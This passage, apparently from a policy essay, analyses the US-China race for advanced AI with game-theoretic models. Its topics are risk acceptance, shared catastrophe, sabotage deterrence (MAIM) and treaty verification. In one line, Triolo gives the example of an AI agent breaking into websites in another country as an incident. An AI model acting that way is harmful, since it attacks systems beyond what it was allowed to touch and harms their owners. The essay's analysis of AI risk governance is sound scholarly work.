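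Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that just before his summit with Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Roytburg writes that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. After the summit, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and further talks on risks and benefits. Their statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that Washington uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, and Beijing keeps "AI".

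Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to prepare for the channel, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that their interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Six days later the Commerce Department issued its new chip rules, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. On 19 November Xi met Trump again in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human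 control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", without saying what they would be. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

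None of these agreements changes either country's share of anything they are competing for. An incident channel benefits both countries whether they are risk-averse or risk-acceptant, so agreeing to one reveals little about the shape of either's utility function. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The chip rules do affect the shares, but we can infer from them only that the United States wants China to have fewer chips and that China wants more, which is true of any two rivals.

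China's weak demand for the H200 looks more informative, since a state with a convex curve would care little about a modest amount of computing power. Bessent attributes the weak demand to China building its own chip industry. A government that feared another change in American export policy would also hesitate to depend on the H200, whatever its attitude to risk.

Trump's refusal to slow down is also weak evidence of a taste for risk. He opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, and after Shenzhen he accepted "reasonable" regulation only if it did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". But he also believes the United States is well ahead, and that confidence alone could explain his refusal. A risk-neutral president who put the chance of ending ahead at 80 per cent would turn down an agreement to finish level unless an unrestrained race was very costly. If Chinese leaders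 believe they can catch up, as McGuire suggests, they too could refuse to freeze the present gap even if they have no taste for risk.

### A high stake is not a convex curve

According to *Bessent* (Frudd 2026), Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen meeting that "whoever wins SI wins". This describes the gap between winning and losing. The shape of a utility curve depends on how much a state values the outcomes in between, which the remark doesn't mention. Someone who stood to win or lose a fortune could say the same and still gladly accept half of it.

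A higher stake makes a settlement harder to find because the cost of war is measured relative to the prize. If a war would do damage that each government values at 100, raising the value of winning from 500 to 10,000 cuts the cost from 0.2 to 0.01 of the prize. For two similar states at even odds, the risk exponent that closes the bargaining range then falls from 1.74 to 1.03. If AI will decide everything, as some people say, even slightly convex preferences would matter, but that claim is not evidence that states have such preferences.

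Bessent's remark "We must stay ahead" comes closer, because it seems to rule out a tie. But his reason was that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he blamed for cyberattacks. That fear of falling behind makes the bottom of the curve steep, which points towards concavity. Evidence for convexity would be a government that privately preferred an even chance of being a year ahead or a year behind to a reliable guarantee of staying level. Public speeches can't provide this, since a government that hopes for better terms has a reason to sound as if it would accept only victory.

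### Where a gamble would make sense

A convex utility curve over wealth is implausible for any government whose aims a large fortune could mostly satisfy. A convex curve over computing power is plausible only below the minimum needed to build competitive systems. Convexity is most likely over lead time, provided that governments can't make binding promises to share the proceeds and expect dominance to require a somewhat longer lead than any they could get by agreement. Even then, they would have to prefer dominance to a balance of power more strongly than they prefer a balance to being dominated.

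A country that is already losing may meet these conditions more easily than a leader. Suppose that being more than a year behind means being dominated, and that one country expects to end 18 months behind. A concession worth three months would still leave it dominated, so it would lose nothing by rejecting the offer for a small chance of catching up. A concession worth seven months would leave it 11 months behind and independent, but would end the leader's dominance. The leader will offer that much only if it values dominance only slightly more than a balance of power, or if it fears the consequences of the other country's gamble.

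## When a race or an attack over advanced AI beats a settlement

Two governments willing to gamble on gaining a lead in advanced AI might still avoid an unrestrained race if it could ruin them both. The winner of a war over a province gets the province, but an AI race could end with systems that nobody controls, which would be a disaster even for the country that built them. The appeal of the race therefore depends on how likely that disaster is and how much worse it would be than losing.

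### A race with a shared catastrophe

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't estimate anything. Two equally capable states agree about the odds, and both have a risk exponent of 2. They can split the gains from AI evenly, which gives each a utility of 0.25, or they can race. With probability k, the race ends in a catastrophe for both. Otherwise each has an even chance of winning everything or getting nothing. Winning has a utility of 1, losing 0 and the catastrophe −L, so racing is worth

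0.5(1 − k) − kL

to each state. Because the two states are alike, a division acceptable to both exists only if the race is worth no more than an even split:

0.5(1 − k) − kL ≤ 0.25, or k ≥ 0.25/(0.5 + L).

The table shows how likely the catastrophe must be before such a division exists.

| Risk exponent of both states | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any chance | any chance | any chance |
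| 1.5 | 29% | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 15% |

Risk-neutral states value an even split at 0.5, so any positive chance of catastrophe, k, makes the race worse than the split. A liking for risk raises the k above which states prefer the split, but this threshold has a limit. If the loss from catastrophe, L, is 1, both states would prefer the split whenever k is more than a third, even if half the gains were worth nothing to them.

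The calculation assumes that the settlement is safe. If AI developed under a treaty still had a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the threshold for an exponent of 2 and L = 1 would rise from 17 to 21 per cent. A government choosing between a race and a settlement therefore needs to know how much risk the race adds, which it can't infer from a high overall risk from AI.

### How bad the catastrophe has to be

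A state can like the gamble between losing and winning and still fear the catastrophe. The exponent describes how the state values shares between nothing and everything, while L measures how much worse the catastrophe is than getting nothing. A state with L = 0 considers domination by its rival as bad as a disaster that ruins both countries.

We could find a government's L by asking for the highest chance of catastrophe it would accept to turn certain defeat into victory. That chance is 1/(1 + L), which is 50 per cent when L is 1 and 10 per cent when L is 9. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for managing the rivalry over AI far more capable than people, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe this kind of choice, in which a competitor may have to risk human extinction or lose the race.

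Estimates of the risk from advanced AI vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent. It also cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent, though "bad" includes many outcomes less severe than catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues assume 15 per cent in their own model.

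If racing had a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, two states with an exponent of 2 would prefer an even split only if L was at least 4.5. At 15 per cent, an L of 1.17 would be enough. Experts disagree so much about the risk that, for many values of L, the choice between racing and settling depends on whose estimate is used. None of the survey figures isolates the risk that racing adds. Most of the people surveyed also don't run governments, and a president who thinks the risk is negligible will act on that belief whatever the median researcher thinks.

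### When cooperation produces more

Cooperation can also make a settlement attractive by increasing the total gains. Suppose the race has no risk of catastrophe, so it is worth 0.5 to each state, but cooperation would increase the gains from 1 to T. An even split then gives each state T/2, with a utility of (T/2)². This reaches 0.5 when T is about 1.41, so cooperation has to increase the gains by about 41 per cent for an even split to match the race.

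The increase would have to be 26 per cent with an exponent of 1.5, and 59 per cent with an exponent of 3. It never has to be more than 100 per cent, because doubling the total gives each state as much in peace as it could get by winning. A risk of catastrophe reduces the increase needed. If k is 10 per cent and L is 1, cooperation has to add only 18 per cent.

This assumes that the same utility curve still applies as the total grows, and that only cooperation produces the extra gains. If the winner of a race could get the larger total too, the race and the split would rise in value by the same proportion, and the states would still prefer to race. So the prospect of enormous wealth from AI would lead states with this curve to settle only if cooperation produced wealth that a victor couldn't.

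### Races between states that don't like risk

In most formal models of AI races, the players race even though none of them is risk-acceptant. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thought in most economic and military tasks. Each can proceed at a normal pace or accelerate by taking fewer precautions. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

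A country with a slow rival gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 1, B is 0 and x is 0.3, so that a country that accelerates alone improves its prospects by 0.2. If c is 0.15, both countries accelerate and get 0.35 each, although each would have had 0.5 at the normal pace. If c is 0.25, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that stays slow while its rival accelerates still suffers the cost and is less likely to win.

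If the two countries in this model cooperate, one of them still develops advanced AI first and takes the whole prize, and each has an even chance of being first. This amounts to a costless lottery, which both would prefer to the faster race whatever their attitude to risk. They race anyway because neither can commit to the slower pace.

The moratorium modelled by Roussel and colleagues has the same structure. Two states can pause to maximise safety or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and in either case one of them eventually wins. When losing safely is worth 0, their cost of catastrophe is the same quantity as L. Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states that are fairly sure how to build superintelligence:

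- If L is below 1.59, each state races even if the other pauses.
- If L is between 1.59 and 8.86, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If L is above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does.

In the same model, the states could agree on an even division instead of a safe contest. A state that breaks the agreement and races alone wins 82 per cent of the time. Risk-neutral states value the division at 0.5, the same as the safe contest, so they keep to it if L is at least 1.59. States with an exponent of 2 value it at only 0.25, so they keep to it only if L is at least 3.63. Risk acceptance therefore makes a division harder to keep as well as harder to agree on.

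Fear of catastrophe may do nothing to slow a country that expects its rival to go ahead anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two risk-neutral states that are close to deploying AGI. Suppose the system would be safe with probability 0.8, safe AGI is worth 100 to the first country to deploy it, deployment costs 10, and a catastrophe costs each country 1,000. The first to deploy expects

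0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130,

while the other expects −200. Each would rather be first, although both would be better off at 0 if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe cost 10,000, the figures would be −1,930 and −2,000, and being first would still be better by 70. The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison because it is equally likely whichever country deploys.

This cancellation assumes that someone will deploy. An enforceable agreement to wait would bring the catastrophe back into the comparison, so the lack of enforcement is again what causes the race. Tan suggests sharing the prize so that the second country loses less. With a catastrophe cost of 1,000, that country would need almost 49 per cent of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too early. But like any promise to share the proceeds of a lead, this would need enforcement.

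Competitors can sometimes restrain themselves without a treaty. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to "pace the frontier" so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising firms would do this voluntarily. In their model, safety improves at a steady rate, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety. Both firms race when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate risk they may race or pace, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

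Suppose profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms raced and by 5 per cent if both kept pace with safety, and that racing adds a constant risk of disaster. Two firms that are level then prefer pacing once that risk is about 5 per cent a year. The firms maximise expected profit, but their profits are convex in their lead. For example, if a lead doubles the leader's profit and halves the follower's, an even chance of leading or following is worth 1.25 times as much as a tie. But two firms racing at full speed from a tie stay level, so they never face this gamble when both race. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

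### Attacking a rival's project

A country that can't win the race could try to stop its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence based on this threat. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible steps, from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres, and gives precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

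Even a risk-neutral state could have good reason to carry out the threat of sabotage. Suppose it expects to get nothing if its rival succeeds. Sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of restoring a balance worth 0.5 to the state, but retaliation would reduce its payoff by 0.1, so sabotage is worth 0.3. The state would prefer an enforceable promise of half the gains, which is worth 0.5, but the rival could break such a promise once it was dominant. Shifts in power cause preventive wars in the same way.

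A taste for risk would make the deterrent weaker. If both states have an exponent of 2, the balance is worth only 0.25 to each, so the same sabotage is worth 0.1. If retaliation lowered the attacker's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, a risk-neutral state would still attack, but a state with an exponent of 2 would not. Such a state is also more tempted to try for dominance. Suppose a failed attempt returns it to the balance and lowers its payoff by another 0.2. The rival must have at least a 71 per cent chance of detecting and stopping the attempt to deter a risk-neutral state, and 79 per cent to deter a state with an exponent of 2.

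Critics doubt that the chance of stopping a project would be so high. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that states would have no clear threshold for attacking, and recommends mutual restraint instead of threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if states learn to protect their projects from hackers and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which they consider dangerously unstable.

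Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They want to turn that impulse into a stable deterrent. Their reply is strongest if leaders expect a rival to dominate them. Accordingly, the first premise of IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.

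In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not make a reliable disarming strike against a nuclear-armed country possible. Nobody could test such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its weapons from computer networks. Even a state with a huge economic lead therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders may still attack if they wrongly believe a rival is about to neutralise their deterrent.

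*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) considers attacks meant to secure the advantages of AGI and attacks meant to deny them to a rival. The belief that AGI will transform the balance of power could motivate either. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the same belief to argue against a US race to superintelligence. It argues that if superintelligence would be decisive and states put survival first, a race also raises the danger of a great-power war, since a government that thinks the prize justifies racing can't consistently assume that its rival will calmly accept losing it.

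Countries could reduce these dangers by making it less bad to come second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled attacks, instead of trying to win or slow the race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, two equal states can sustain a pause once L reaches 0.81 instead of 1.59. A state that finds losing more tolerable also has less reason to attack.

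### What verification could enforce

Inspectors can make a settlement last only if each state prefers the settlement to what it would get if they caught it cheating. Suppose racing has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and L is 1, so an open race is worth 0.2 to each state. A state that secretly breaks a treaty runs the same risk but otherwise wins, which is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If inspectors catch it in time, both states race and it gets 0.2.

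Two risk-neutral states would keep a treaty that divided the gains evenly if the chance of detecting cheating was at least 25 per cent. For two risk-acceptant states with a utility exponent of 2, the chance would have to be about 88 per cent. Both pairs prefer the treaty to an open race, but the risk-acceptant states need much better inspectors because they give up less by cheating.

If the chance of catastrophe is only 10 per cent, an open race is worth 0.35 to each state. States with an exponent of 2 then prefer the race to an even split, and even perfect verification wouldn't change that. They might prefer to draw lots for the right to develop the most advanced AI, with the loser giving up its own programme. But the loser would rather restart the race, just as the loser of a lottery over territory would rather fight, and inspectors could report this but not prevent it.

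To enforce the draw, someone would have to control the loser's chips or be able to shut down its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss inspections and joint off-switches, and they doubt that treaties would hold without force behind them. But if each country could shut down the other's systems, the loser could also disable the winner's. Threatened sabotage also can't protect the winner from a loser who would prefer a balance between the two states, although it can protect such a balance.

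A slower race is easier to enforce than a draw because, if the technology is decisive, the winner doesn't need the loser to hand anything over. Inspectors only have to check that both countries keep to the agreed pace and precautions. Tan expects verification to work well while neither country is close to AGI, but to fail near the end, when the country that is behind can see that it is losing. Suppose the trailing country's chance of winning has fallen to 10 per cent, and a reckless sprint would raise it to 40 per cent if no catastrophe occurred. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and L = 1, the sprint is worth 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26, compared with 0.1 for keeping the agreement, so the country would sprint whatever its risk exponent.

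Each side also has to detect cheating early enough to respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Inspectors could count large data centres more easily than find a better training method.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume that includes Fearon's chapter, explain why AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons. Its civilian and military uses are often technically identical, so inspectors would need access to both countries' commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to have recognisable hardware or verifiable watermarks. This could help enforce limits on military uses, but a country could still gain a decisive lead with a system built and labelled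 as civilian.
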